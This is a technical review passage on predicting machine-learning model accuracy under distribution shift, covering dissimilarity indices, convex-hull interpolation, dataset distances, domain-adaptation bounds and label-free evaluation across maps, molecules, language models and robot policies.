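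Kim proposed the measure for choosing test inputs. Retraining on inputs chosen for their surprise raised accuracy on deliberately altered inputs by up to 77.5%. This is evidence that surprising inputs make useful training examples, but it does not show how accurately surprise predicts errors in new conditions. A survey, *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), called for further work on whether surprise can show where a model stops behaving correctly.

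### The dissimilarity index and its threshold

A distance of 3 means little until one knows how far apart the training points are. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, solve this with a dissimilarity index for models that predict environmental maps. They first scale each property by its standard deviation and multiply it by its importance to the model. They then divide the distance from the new point to its nearest training point by the average distance $\bar d$ between all pairs of training points:

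$$DI(x) = \frac{\min_i \|x - x_i\|}{\bar d}$$

Suppose there are three training points, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), already scaled and equally weighted. The distances between them are 1, 1 and 1.41, which average 1.14. The point (0.5, 0.5) is 0.71 from its nearest training point, so its index is 0.71/1.14, or 0.62. The point (2, 1) is 1.41 from its nearest training point, (1, 0), so its index is 1.24.

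The weights can greatly change the index. The point (1, 5) has an index of 3.6 with equal weights, but if the model ignores the second property, the index is 0 because (1, 5) and (1, 0) differ only in that property.

Meyer and Pebesma take the threshold from the training data. Cross-validation divides the data into parts, called folds, and tests the model on each fold after training it on the others. They compute each training point's index relative to the nearest point in another fold, and use the 95th percentile as the threshold. If each of the three points above is its own fold, its nearest neighbour is 1 unit away, so all three have an index of 0.88 and the threshold is also 0.88. The point (0.5, 0.5) is therefore inside the "area of applicability" and (2, 1) is outside it.

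Within that area, the model's average error should match its cross-validation error, but individual predictions can still be badly wrong.

### The dispute over convex hulls

Another way to draw the boundary is to ask whether an input lies between the training examples. The convex hull of a dataset contains every point that is a weighted average of its examples:

$$x = \sum_i \lambda_i x_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1$$

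For the three training points above, the hull is a triangle. A prediction counts as interpolation if its input is inside the hull or on its edge, and as extrapolation if its input is outside. People often assume that networks interpolate well and extrapolate badly.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that this distinction is no use for predicting performance, because almost every new input lies outside the hull once it has more than about 100 dimensions. They cite a theorem about points drawn evenly from a ball with $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, a new point almost certainly lies outside the hull of $N$ earlier ones if

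$$N < \frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

For 100 dimensions, the right-hand side is about 11 trillion. It is this large because most of a high-dimensional ball's volume is near its surface. In 100 dimensions, 99.4% of the volume lies in the outermost 5% of the radius. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already concluded that data with many intrinsic dimensions require extrapolation even when the distribution stays the same.

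Balestriero and colleagues found the same effect in embeddings. They took a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, whose embedding has 512 numbers. They kept 10, 20 or 30 of these at random and counted the test images inside the hull of the training images:

| Images | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95% | 52% | 14% |
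| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

They conclude that being outside the hull is not a sign of poor performance, because networks classify such images well. *Over-parameterization* (2022) also reports that image classification requires extrapolation, in an embedding with only 64 dimensions, but adds that the test images lie only a limited distance outside the hull.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replies that earlier researchers looked for the convex hull of the training data in the wrong space. Suppose two training examples show an object at different orientations, and two neurons respond with (1, 0) to the first and (0, 1) to the second. If the responses follow a quarter circle as the object turns, the halfway orientation gives (0.71, 0.71). That point is outside the hull, which is the straight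 line between the two training responses, even though the object's orientation is exactly between the two training orientations.

To find such underlying dimensions, he trained autoencoders to compress the outputs of a 128-neuron layer into 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers and then reconstruct them. Four to eight numbers were enough for the original network to classify handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images about as accurately from the reconstruction as from the original outputs. In this compressed space, most test images lay inside the hull of the training images.

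Compression makes this result easier to obtain, because hulls fill more of a space with fewer dimensions. Balestriero and colleagues had shown that reducing dimensions can be misleading, using the corners of a high-dimensional cube. No corner lies inside the hull of the others, but many appear to when common methods are used to draw them in two dimensions. Bonnasse-Gahot's compression preserved accuracy, which is a good answer to this concern because it shows that the compression kept the information needed for the task. The two results are compatible because they describe hulls in different spaces.

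His second experiment matters more for prediction. With 16 numbers, about half the test images lay inside the hull, so he could compare hull membership with distance to the nearest training image. Distance was much more closely related than hull membership to whether the network was right. Images outside the hull but near a training image usually got the right answer, while images inside it but far from any training image were more likely to get a wrong one. The triangle shows how this can happen. The point (0.5, 0.5), on its edge, counts as interpolation but has a dissimilarity index of 0.62, while the point (−0.1, 0) counts as extrapolation but has an index of only 0.09.

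The relation was less consistent for simple networks that performed poorly on CIFAR-10. The test images all resembled the training images, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about new operating conditions. But it does suggest that hull membership is the wrong thing to measure, and Bonnasse-Gahot agrees with Balestriero and colleagues on this point.

### Results for maps

Meyer and Pebesma tested their index on maps, where the new conditions are places without measurements. They trained random forests, not neural networks, on 972 prediction tasks simulated from climate data for Europe, each with 25 to 100 training locations. They had invented the quantity to be predicted, so they knew its true value everywhere.

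With the threshold at the 95th percentile, the error inside the area of applicability differed from the cross-validation error by only 0.002 on average. They examined one map with 50 training locations in detail. Its true values ran from 0 to 1, and the table gives the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error:

| Part of the map | Error | Correlation between prediction and truth |
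|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation on the training locations | 0.08 | |
| Inside the area of applicability | 0.07 | 0.97 |
| Outside the area of applicability | 0.38 | 0.16 |

The index had a correlation of 0.71 with the size of the error, or 0.62 without the importance weights. The weighted index therefore accounted for about half of the variation in error on this map. Disagreement between the forest's trees, a common measure of uncertainty, had a quite different pattern from the errors.

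These conditions favoured the index because the simulated quantity depended only on the climate data, so a lack of similar training examples was the main source of error. Meyer and Pebesma expect a weaker relation when the available properties are poor predictors. They also note that taking the logarithm of a property leaves a random forest's predictions unchanged but can move the boundary of the area considerably.

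The quality of the threshold depends on the cross-validation used to set it. A second example had 500 training locations in 50 clusters. Leaving out whole clusters gave a predicted error of 0.039, compared with an actual error of 0.043 inside the area. Leaving out random locations gave a predicted error of 0.021 and an actual error of 0.024, but only for a much smaller area close to the clusters.

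Their software can now estimate the error from both the distance to the training data and the density of training points nearby, rather than only drawing a single boundary (Meyer, Milà and colleagues, 2024, *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models*).

### Results for molecules

Chemists have used distance for longer. Meyer and Pebesma cite a 2004 paper by Sheridan and colleagues as an early example. Later studies of several chemical properties mostly support the approach. Some of the models in these studies are not neural networks.

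*CAESAR models for developmental toxicity* reports results for 58 test compounds, each scored by its average similarity to the three compounds most like it. The average score was 0.829 for the 49 compounds that the model classified correctly and 0.717 for the 9 that it misclassified. If scores in both groups follow bell curves with the reported spreads, a randomly chosen correctly classified compound would score higher than a randomly chosen misclassified one about 86% of the time. However, nine errors is a small sample, and the three similar compounds could come from the test set as well as the training set, so the score is not purely a distance to the training data.

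*The METLIN small molecule dataset for machine learning-based retention time prediction*, a larger study, predicted how long molecules take to pass through a chromatography column. It found smaller errors for molecules that were at least 90% similar to at least one training molecule (n = 5,607). The difference was highly statistically significant, but with thousands of molecules even a small difference can be. The study found no such effect at 95% similarity, perhaps because a molecule needs several neighbours that close before they help.

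Leaving a whole class of molecules out of the training data is closer to testing a new operating condition. *Ion mobility collision cross-section atlas for known and unknown metabolite annotation* did this for five broad classes in turn, with a model that predicts collision cross-section, a measure of a molecule's size as it drifts through gas. The relative error was 3.14% for the excluded classes, nearly double the 1.63% for the included ones, though that may still be accurate enough for some uses.

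*Quantitative surface field analysis* reports errors in predicting how strongly a molecule binds to a protein. When test and training molecules differed by only a few atoms, the error was about 0.5 logarithmic units, so a typical prediction was wrong by a factor of about 3. The error rose to about 0.7 units in harder cases and to between 0.9 and 1.5 units, a factor of 8 to 32, on large public datasets. The model could still identify strongly binding molecules with new structures, so a chemist might accept its predictions when looking for promising candidates, even though they would be far too inaccurate for setting a dose.

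Distance between molecules may not be the right concept. In *V2Rho-FNO*, Jin, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained a neural operator, a network that turns one function into another, to predict where a molecule's electrons are from the electric potential throughout space. They argue that it should work on molecules unlike any in the training data if the training potentials cover enough of the possible ones.

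They trained the operator without fluorine and then tested it on molecules containing fluorine. The predictions were still qualitatively correct, but the loss was about ten times higher than in a test on randomly chosen molecules. To measure coverage, they propose another nearest-neighbour distance, from a new potential to the nearest training potential, after reducing both to the strengths of their low-frequency waves. They give no figures for how closely this distance follows the error, so the tenfold rise is evidence that a new element can increase the loss, but not that the distance would have predicted the increase.

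### Results for soft magnetic materials

In a more direct comparison, Jha and colleagues trained neural operators to predict how two soft magnetic structures, a gripper and a positioning platform, deform under load, using data from 200 simulations of each. They measured the errors in four quantities, such as the width of the gripper's opening. They then divided each error by the largest they would tolerate and took the highest of the four results, so a value of 1 or less is acceptable.

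Within the training range, the gripper network had a median error of 0.14, and 29 of 30 predictions were acceptable. The researchers then tested it on softer material under larger forces, with 21 magnetic fields in each condition:

| Distance outside the training range | Median error | Acceptable predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 1.35 | 9 of 21 |
| 0.58 | 2.30 | 3 of 21 |
| 0.85 | 5.70 | 0 of 21 |
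| 1.07 | 11.37 | 0 of 21 |

Error rose with distance across all four conditions, but with so few, chance alone would produce this order one time in 24. All four also depart from the training data in the same direction.

The distance cannot explain why some predictions are better than others within the same condition. Only the magnetic field varies within a condition, and it stays inside its training range, so all 21 inputs in a condition are the same distance from the training data. At a distance of 0.33, nine of the 21 predictions were acceptable.

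The scale does not carry over to the other structure either. By the same formula, the platform's test inputs were between 3.2 and 6.4 outside the range, but their median error was only 1.15. The distances are large because the formula divides by the width of the training range, which was narrow for the platform's forces. The two structures have somewhat different tolerances, so their errors are not strictly comparable. However, a threshold chosen on the gripper would have rejected all of the platform's test inputs, including the nine with acceptable predictions.

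To predict individual errors, Jha and colleagues combined the distance outside the range and the distance to the nearest known input with two checks of how well each prediction satisfied the equations of mechanics. On 30 test cases per structure, the rank correlation between estimated and actual error was 0.88 for the gripper and −0.11 for the platform. For the platform, the estimator rejected 28 of the 30 predictions, including eight of the nine acceptable ones, and accepted one bad prediction. The platform's estimator may have done worse partly because the researchers fitted and adjusted it on only 32 labelled cases, compared with 146 for the gripper's.

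Distance outside the original training range also goes out of date when a network learns from new data. After training on 16 more simulations from the softer, more heavily loaded conditions, the gripper network's median error in the furthest condition fell from 11.37 to about 1.1, but that condition's distance outside the original range was still 1.07. The distance to the nearest known input changes as data are added, so it is the better choice for a network that developers keep updating.

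### Distant successes and nearby failures

A network's error on a new input depends on how far the input is from the training data, and also on how the true relation behaves between them. If the relation continues in a simple way and the network continues it in the same way, a prediction far from the data can be very accurate.

In *Distant generalization by feedforward neural networks*, Rataj (2018) trained networks to predict the brightness of each point in two small pictures from its coordinates, with a large region missing from the training data. In one picture, straight bars crossed the missing region, and all four networks continued them correctly. The other picture also contained circles, and four networks of the same design filled the region with what looked like random marks. The missing points were equally far from the training data in both pictures, so no distance based on coordinates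 could have predicted the difference.

Mathematicians can sometimes say in advance when extrapolation will work. *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves that, for certain classes of smooth functions with very many input variables, the error can shrink steadily with more data even outside the region the data came from. But the result applies only if the target function belongs to such a class, and a distance computed from the inputs alone can't show whether it does.

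Failures close to the training data are more worrying, because a small distance looks like a reason to trust the prediction. Two nearly identical molecules can have very different effects if they differ in a fragment that matters. Deliberate attacks on image networks exploit the same weakness by making changes too small to see. In a concept shift such as the jam maker's, the network can be wrong even at a distance of zero, because the correct output for the same input has changed.

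A large distance is therefore better evidence that the held-out accuracy may not apply than that the answer is wrong. Meyer and Pebesma interpret their index this way, regarding predictions outside the area of applicability as highly uncertain because the model's success there is unknown.

### Counting instead of measuring for language models

Finding the nearest training example for a large language model is often impractical, because the training text may run to trillions of words, or impossible, because many developers keep it secret. The meaning of "nearest" is also unclear, since a question can be new as a whole while every fact needed to answer it appears thousands of times in the text. Researchers with access to the training text therefore count how often a question's names, numbers or word sequences occur in it.

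*Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022) tested language models on arithmetic and unit conversion. The models had been trained on the Pile, a public collection of text, and were more accurate when the numbers in a problem were common in that text. In some cases, accuracy on the most frequent tenth of numbers was more than 70 percentage points higher than on the least frequent tenth. The rules of arithmetic are the same for rare numbers, so a model that had fully learned them should not have shown such a gap.

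For factual questions, it is useful to count the training documents that mention both the subject of the question and its answer, as Kandpal, Deng and colleagues did in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, also from 2022. The accuracy of BLOOM, a large open model, rose from about 25% on questions with around ten such documents to over 55% on those with around ten thousand. Questions about common facts might simply be easier, so the researchers also trained a model without some of the relevant documents. It did worse on the corresponding questions, which is stronger evidence that the documents themselves improve accuracy.

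When the training text is secret, researchers can instead estimate how probable a piece of text is in ordinary writing. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on decoding messages in a simple cipher. GPT-4 succeeded 51% of the time when the hidden message was a probable sentence but only 13% when it was an improbable one. In a 2024 follow-up, OpenAI's o1 did much better but was still more accurate on probable sentences.

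If a test question appears word for word in the training text, the model may have memorised the answer, so a correct answer is poor evidence of how it will do on new questions. In 2020, OpenAI checked GPT-3's training data for such overlap by looking for shared sequences of, typically, 13 words. For most of the tests, removing the overlapping questions changed the score little. But this kind of search misses translations and paraphrases, so finding no overlap does not prove that a question is new to the model.

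## Distance between the training data and a sample from the new conditions

A developer who has collected unlabelled inputs from the new conditions can measure the distance between the whole sample and the training data, instead of scoring one input at a time. This distance summarises the size of the shift in a single number. If accuracy falls steadily as the distance grows, the developer can use the distance to help predict accuracy without labels.

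### Three ways to measure the distance

Researchers usually calculate these distances from embeddings, because raw pixel values are as misleading for datasets as for single images. In the formulas below, $S$ is the training data and $T$ is the new data.

The Fréchet distance summarises each dataset by its average embedding $\mu$ and its covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

$$\text{FD}(S,T) = \|\mu_S - \mu_T\|^2 + \text{Tr}\bigl(\Sigma_S + \Sigma_T - 2(\Sigma_S\Sigma_T)^{1/2}\bigr)$$

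$\text{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the embedding is a single number, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. For example, if the training embeddings have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and those from the new conditions have an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, the distance is $(3 - 0)^2 + (2 - 1)^2 = 10$.

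The Fréchet distance depends only on averages and covariances, so it misses any other difference between the datasets. Suppose half of the training values are −1 and half are 1, while a quarter of the new values are −√2, half are 0 and a quarter are √2. Both datasets have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the distance between them is zero, even though they share no values.

The maximum mean discrepancy compares individual examples instead. It uses a similarity function $k$, often a bell curve such as $k(x,y) = e^{-\|x-y\|^2/2}$, which is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for distant ones:

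$$\text{MMD}^2(S,T) = \text{average } k \text{ within } S + \text{average } k \text{ within } T - 2 \times \text{average } k \text{ between } S \text{ and } T$$

In the same example, the average similarity is 0.568 within the training data, 0.561 within the new data and 0.546 between them. The squared discrepancy is about 0.04, so this measure detects the difference. The discrepancy depends on the width of the bell curve. If the curve is very wide, all pairs look alike, and if it is very narrow, no two different examples look alike.

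The third distance depends on how easily a classifier can separate the two datasets. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, first consider searching every possible set of inputs for the one whose probability changes most. They reject this because no finite sample is enough to estimate the result for arbitrary distributions, and because it counts differences that could not affect the classifiers in question. They search only the sets that some classifier $h$ from a chosen family $H$ can pick out:

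$$d_H(S,T) = 2\,\max_{h \in H}\,\bigl|\Pr_S[h(x)=1] - \Pr_T[h(x)=1]\bigr|$$

To estimate this divergence, one takes equal numbers of inputs from both datasets, labels the training inputs 0 and the new ones 1, and trains a classifier to separate them. If this domain classifier has an error rate of $e$, the estimate is $2(1-2e)$. Random guessing gives an error of 50% and an estimate of 0, an error of 10% gives 1.6, and perfect separation gives the maximum of 2. Finding the best classifier in the family is usually too hard, so estimates tend to be too low.

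### The bound on error in the new conditions

Ben-David and colleagues used their divergence to prove an upper limit on a classifier's error in new conditions, for tasks with two possible answers. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it is

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{H\Delta H}(S,T) + \lambda$$

This version halves a divergence that ranges from 0 to 2. Some later works omit the ½, so comparing figures requires checking which convention each work uses.

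The term $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is the classifier's error on the training distribution, which a held-out set can estimate. The middle term is the same kind of divergence for a richer family of rules, each of which picks out the inputs on which two classifiers from $H$ disagree. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest total error that any single classifier in $H$ can achieve on both distributions:

$$\lambda = \min_{h' \in H}\,\bigl[\varepsilon_S(h') + \varepsilon_T(h')\bigr]$$

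If $\lambda$ is large, no classifier in the family works well in both conditions. Calculating it requires labels from the new conditions.

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier that achieves $\lambda$. Whenever $h$ is wrong in the new conditions, either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree, so the error of $h$ there is at most the error of $h^*$ plus their rate of disagreement. By the definition of the divergence, that rate is at most $\tfrac12 d_{H\Delta H}$ higher in the new conditions than in the old ones. In the old conditions, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree at a rate no greater than the sum of their errors. Adding these amounts gives the bound.

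The greengrocer's network shows what the bound is worth. Its error in the first shop is 10%. Suppose another shop sells the same mixture of peaches but photographs them under a yellow lamp, and the family $H$ contains every rule based on spots and colour. No such rule has an error below 10% in either shop, so $\lambda$ is 20%. The bound then depends on how well the domain classifier separates the two sets of photographs:

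| Error of the domain classifier | Divergence | Half of it | Bound on the network's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 30% |
| 40% | 0.4 | 0.20 | 50% |
| 25% | 1.0 | 0.50 | 80% |
| 15% | 1.4 | 0.70 | 100% |
| 2% | 1.92 | 0.96 | 126% |

When the domain classifier's error falls to 15%, the bound reaches 100%, which no network's error can exceed anyway. Yellow photographs are very easy to recognise, so a classifier error of 2% is realistic for the lamp, and the resulting bound of 126% gives no information. If the network can still detect the spots, its true error is 10%.

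The jam maker's shop has the opposite problem. Its photographs look the same as the first shop's, so the divergence is zero. A rule that labels every peach good would be wrong about 10% of the peaches in the first shop and 1% in the jam maker's, which makes $\lambda$ 11%. The bound is 10% + 0% + 11% = 21%, close to the true error of 19%. But the whole increase from 10% to 21% comes from $\lambda$, which a developer without labels cannot calculate.

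The omitted sampling term is

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2v\ln(2m) + \ln(2/\delta)}{m}}$$

where $m$ is the number of inputs from each dataset, $v$ is a measure of the family's flexibility called the VC dimension, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. For linear classifiers on an embedding of 512 numbers, $v$ is 513. With 10,000 inputs from each dataset and $\delta = 0.05$, the term is about 4, although no error rate can exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 29 million inputs from each. In practice, researchers drop this term and ask whether the others at least rise and fall with the true error.

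### The test on 12,000 networks

*An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers* (Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab, 2021) tested this on about 12,000 image networks. It used three collections of images, each divided into several environments, and trained networks on some environments and tested them on others. RotatedMNIST contains handwritten digits at different angles, and PACS contains pictures in different styles, such as photographs and sketches. VLCS combines several collections of photographs.

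For each set of training environments, they trained networks with 100 random combinations of batch size, learning rate, weight decay and, for the larger networks, dropout. They used half of the data from each new environment to compute the measures and the other half to find the true error. The distance between two datasets depends on the embedding, so it can differ from network to network.

The bound was often loose, mainly because the divergence was high. $\lambda$ was generally small, which means the embeddings contained enough information for one classifier to do well in both the old and the new environments. But the old and new data were easy to separate. Vedantam and colleagues illustrate this with points on a plane. If height separates the two classes, and the training points are on the left and the new points on the right, a classifier based on height works well on both sets. The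 divergence is still high because a vertical line separates the two sets, even though that difference doesn't affect the classifier's answers.

Including $\lambda$ raised the Spearman rank correlation between the bound and the true error from 0.152 to 0.509 in the version with the highest correlation, and from 0.027 to 0.215 in a version based on the simpler divergence $d_H$. A tighter bound didn't necessarily predict the error better. One version was very tight on the rotated digits, but its correlation there was 0.422, compared with 0.567 on VLCS.

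Held-out error alone had a correlation of 0.712, so adding the divergence to it, as the theory requires, made the ranking much worse. This is probably because the divergence varied between networks for reasons unrelated to their errors, and that variation obscured the differences in held-out error.

Since the theory predicted so poorly, Vedantam and colleagues tried a range of other measures. One was predictive entropy, which measures how evenly a network spreads its probabilities over the possible answers:

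$$\text{entropy}(x) = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$$

Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 give an entropy of 0.37, and two equal probabilities give 0.69. Another was based on the Fisher information, which records how strongly the output probabilities respond to changes in the weights:

$$F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_j \frac{1}{p_j(x_i)}\,\nabla_\theta p_j(x_i)\,\nabla_\theta p_j(x_i)^\top$$

It needs no labels because it sums over all possible answers $j$. Vedantam and colleagues computed it on the training data and on the new data, then compared the directions in which changing the weights has the most effect. If these directions match, the network should generalise better. They also measured how strongly the outputs respond to changes in the input, a measure similar to the input-gradient norm.

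The table gives rank correlations with the true error. The last two columns use a formula that combines each measure with held-out error, fitted either once across all combinations of training and test environments or separately for each combination.

| Measure | Alone | With held-out error, one formula | With held-out error, separate formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out error | 0.712 | | |
| Entropy on the new data | 0.734 | 0.777 | 0.812 |
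| Entropy on the training data | 0.598 | 0.712 | 0.705 |
| Match of Fisher information | 0.441 | 0.092 | 0.727 |
| Response to changes in the input | 0.420 | 0.762 | 0.834 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy, bell curve | 0.283 | 0.560 | 0.829 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy, means and covariances | 0.100 | 0.733 | 0.808 |
| $H\Delta H$ divergence | 0.154 | 0.336 | 0.772 |
| Sharpness | 0.117 | 0.710 | 0.713 |

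Vedantam and colleagues describe entropy, Fisher information and maximum mean discrepancy as good predictors. These measures did better than the divergence, but only entropy on the new data ranked the networks better than held-out error did. Its advantage came from the digits, where its correlation was 0.853, compared with 0.744 for held-out error. It did worse than held-out error on VLCS (0.557 against 0.625) and PACS (0.662 against 0.732). Entropy gave the best result in the table, but it is a measure of the network's outputs, not a distance between datasets.

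Other measures' results on the digits were also a poor guide to their results elsewhere. The response to input changes had a correlation of 0.83 on the digits but about zero on VLCS and PACS. The correlation for Fisher information varied less, at 0.585 on the digits, 0.368 on VLCS and 0.212 on PACS.

The high values in the last column are hard to use in practice because fitting a separate formula for each new environment requires labelled results from other networks in that environment, and a developer with those labels could usually test the network directly. With a single formula for all environments, adding the bell-curve version of maximum mean discrepancy reduced the correlation from 0.712 to 0.560. The same distance evidently corresponds to different losses of accuracy in different environments.

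All these correlations compare networks within one combination of training and test environments, and the table averages them over the combinations. They therefore show how well a measure can be used to choose between networks for a given shift, but not whether it can identify the harder of two new conditions. In the study's one example of comparing conditions, networks trained on digits rotated by 30 to 75 degrees did better at 15 degrees than at 0. Held-out error cannot predict this difference because each network has the same held-out error for both conditions, but the networks' entropy was lower at 15 degrees.

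### Learning the relation from altered datasets

Predicting accuracy from distance requires knowing how much accuracy the network loses as the distance grows. Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, estimate this using artificial shifts. They start with labelled images that the network has not seen and make many altered copies of the whole set. For each copy, they replace the backgrounds with patches of another photograph and apply three of six changes, such as rotation, brightness and sharpness, at random strengths. The objects stay the same, so the labels still apply and they can measure the network's accuracy on each copy.

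They then compute the Fréchet distance from the training data to each copy, using the network's embedding, and fit a straight line:

$$\hat a = w_0 + w_1\,\text{FD}(S,T)$$

If the line is $\hat a = 0.90 - 0.02\,\text{FD}$, a new dataset at a distance of 10 has a predicted accuracy of 70%. Deng and Zheng also trained a small regression network as an alternative to the line. Its inputs are the distance, the average embedding and a compressed version of the covariance matrix.

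They made 3,000 altered datasets of handwritten digits and 1,600 of natural images, and used 2,000 and 1,000 of these for fitting. The rank correlation between distance and accuracy was about −0.91 for both. They then predicted accuracy on five real datasets:

| New dataset | Observed accuracy | Straight line | Regression network |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 25.5% | 26.3% | 27.5% |
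| Handwritten digits (USPS) | 64.1% | 50.1% | 64.1% |
| PASCAL photographs | 86.1% | 83.9% | 87.8% |
| Caltech photographs | 93.4% | 79.8% | 89.4% |
| ImageNet photographs | 88.8% | 83.2% | 91.8% |

The straight line's predictions were off by 7.3 points on average, and the regression network's by 2.1. Five datasets is a small sample, and the classifier had been pretrained on ImageNet, so that dataset was not entirely new to it. Even so, the regression network's result is good for a prediction made without labels from the new data.

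The Caltech result shows why relying on distance alone is risky. The Caltech photographs are easy to classify because they have plain backgrounds and prominent objects. But the training photographs, from a collection called COCO, have much busier backgrounds, so the distance between the two is large and the straight line predicts low accuracy. It ranks the three collections of photographs in exactly the reverse of the correct order, despite the correlation of −0.91 on the altered datasets. The regression network receives the average embedding as well as the distance, and Deng and Zheng suggest that it learned from altered images with plain backgrounds that such a shift can be harmless.

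They also tested alterations that had not been used for fitting, such as covering part of the image, shearing it or changing its colour temperature, on the three collections of photographs. The line still gave reasonable predictions for six of the nine resulting datasets, but failed on the three made from Caltech, as it had on the originals. The regression network had smaller errors than the line on all nine.

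These new alterations are still fairly similar to the old ones. Deng and Zheng acknowledge that the method assumes some combination of their alterations can approximate the real shift. If the new dataset contained entirely different classes, or only ambiguous images, the method would still produce an accuracy estimate, but the estimate would be wrong. They suggest using out-of-distribution detection to reject such cases.

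The choice between a line and a regression network depends partly on the available data. The line has only two parameters, so 50 altered datasets were enough to fit it. The network needed many more datasets, with more images in each.

*Label-Free Model Evaluation with Semi-Structured Dataset Representations* (2021) also fits a regression to altered datasets, but it looks for a more informative description of each dataset. *K-means Clustering Based Feature Consistency Alignment for Label-free Model Evaluation* (2023) notes that such regressions can require labelled data from several new domains. Artificial alterations avoid this need, but only if they resemble the shifts that the network will meet.

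### Predicting a robot's success from edited images

The methods so far require a sample from the new conditions. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) uses edited images instead. Its networks, called policies, use images from two cameras to control a robot arm that picks up objects. To predict how a policy will perform under blue light, the method edits ordinary camera images to look as if the light were blue.

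An image generator makes four edited versions of each image. A second model, which can interpret both images and text, chooses the best one or discards them all if none matches the instruction. The method then scores each edited image by its average distance in the policy's embedding from the $k$ nearest ordinary images. The distance between two embeddings $a$ and $b$ is

$$1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

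which is 0 if they point in the same direction. The predicted success rate is the share of edited images whose score is no higher than a threshold $\tau$.

Majumdar and colleagues set the threshold $\tau$ using the policy's known success rate. If the robot succeeds in 65% of ordinary trials, they choose $\tau$ so that about 65% of held-out ordinary images fall below it. If 20 of 100 blue-light images fall below $\tau$, the predicted success rate under blue light is 20%. This choice of $\tau$ makes the prediction roughly correct for ordinary conditions. Whether it is correct in other conditions has to be tested, because the ordinary images above the threshold are not necessarily the ones on which the robot fails.

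Two policies controlled a real robot in twelve conditions: three colours of light, three colours of table surface, four distracting objects, a person standing nearby and a different table height. Each policy made at least 20 attempts in each condition, for a total of more than 500 trials.

| | Policy with two control modes | Plain diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, edited images | 10 points | 19 points |
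| Rank correlation, edited images | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Average error, real images | 20 points | 21 points |
| Rank correlation, real images | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The method correctly predicted that, for the policy with two control modes, a person near the table would have little effect and a change in table height would have a large effect. In the trials, the new height reduced the policy's success rate from about 65% to 10%. The large effect was hard to guess because the policy's training data contained objects in many positions on the table.

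When a success rate is estimated from 20 trials, chance alone makes it differ from the true rate by an average of at most about 9 points. Noise of that size could explain most of the 10-point error but less than half of the 19-point one, so Majumdar and colleagues are too generous in saying that the 19-point error is roughly within the noise.

The bottom half of the table uses real images from the start of the trials in the new conditions. Surprisingly, the predictions from real images were no more accurate than those from edited ones. This may be partly because each condition had only about 20 real images, compared with 100 edited ones. But the result also suggests that unrealistic editing was not the main source of error, and that the link between distance and failure is imperfect.

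The results also depend on $k$ and on the number of ordinary images used for comparison. Across the settings tested, the rank correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.79 for the policy with two control modes and from 0.17 to 0.75 for the other policy. The headline results use settings that gave correlations near the top of both ranges. A developer without trials in the new conditions would have no such correlations to guide the choice of settings.

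Majumdar and colleagues then used the predictions to decide where to collect more training data. They chose the three conditions with the lowest predicted success and recorded about 100 examples in each. Retraining with these examples multiplied the success rate in those conditions by two to seven. Success also rose by a factor of two to five with colours of light and table surface for which they had collected no new examples. The experiment did not include a comparison with new data from other conditions, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from choosing those three conditions.

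The method can detect only changes that appear in the images. If an object becomes heavier but looks the same, the embedding and the prediction do not change. The edits also have faults, such as adding coloured light without changing the shadows. Because the method uses only the first image of each attempt, it misses problems that arise later.

### Later tests on robots

Distance in a policy's embedding can also help decide which data to collect. *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves* (2025) starts from demonstrations that vary factors such as lighting, camera position and table texture. It trains policies with different numbers of demonstrations for each factor or pair of factors, then fits a curve to their success rates. The curve with the greatest predicted gain indicates which data to collect next. Measuring success rates takes many robot trials, so the researchers also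 tried replacing the success rates with the similarity, in the policy's embedding, between the training images and images from the new conditions.

In the real-robot experiments, policies trained on data chosen by similarity succeeded almost as often as those trained on data chosen by measured success. This suggests that similarity may help rank the options, but it doesn't show that similarity can predict a success rate. The researchers also ran only about 15 trials per policy.

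A more direct approach is to simulate the whole attempt. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) also begins with an edited image, but runs the policy in a video model rather than measuring the image's distance from familiar ones. The video model generates what the cameras would see after each movement, and a person watches the resulting video and judges whether the robot succeeded.

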